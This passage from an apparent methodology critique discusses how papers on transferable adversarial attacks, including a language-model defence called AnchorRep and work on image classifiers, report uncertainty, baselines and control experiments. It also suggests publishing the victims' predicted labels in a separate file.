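*AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that transfer between language models, answers "yes" to the checklist question on statistical uncertainty and clearly explains what it varied. Across four random sets of 30 training prompts, the standard deviation of the attack success rate was at most 1.91% for any defended model. This figure covers only the choice of training prompts, but a reader who saw just the "yes" might assume that the reported uncertainty also covered other random choices.

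The cost objection hardly applies to the basic controls. Five draws of noise on 1,000 images take 5,000 passes through each victim. An attack that computes 200 gradients per image needs 200,000 forward and backward passes through the surrogate. Every paper on transfer between image classifiers can therefore be expected to include:

- the clean error and a zero-budget run
- white-box success and perturbation size, both measured on the saved files
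- a noise baseline with a full description
- a flipped perturbation, if the paper claims that the attack depends on its fit to the image
- confidence intervals, and paired tests for close comparisons.

The choice of other controls should depend on the claim. Using an untrained surrogate requires rerunning the whole attack, so it is worth doing mainly when a paper claims that two models learned the same weakness. Retraining the victims makes sense when the claim is about architecture or training data. Repeating a slow attack with several seeds may take too long on the full test set. With ACA, three runs on 1,000 images would take 96 hours on the L40, but three runs on 100 images would take less than ten hours and still give a rough idea of the variation.

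Authors can also shorten the paper by publishing the victims' predicted labels in a separate file. For 1,000 images, ten victims and six conditions, this file would contain 60,000 labels and take up a few hundred kilobytes. With this file and the correct labels, readers could calculate the clean error and the conditional transfer rate and run the paired tests themselves, even if the paper reported only averages.
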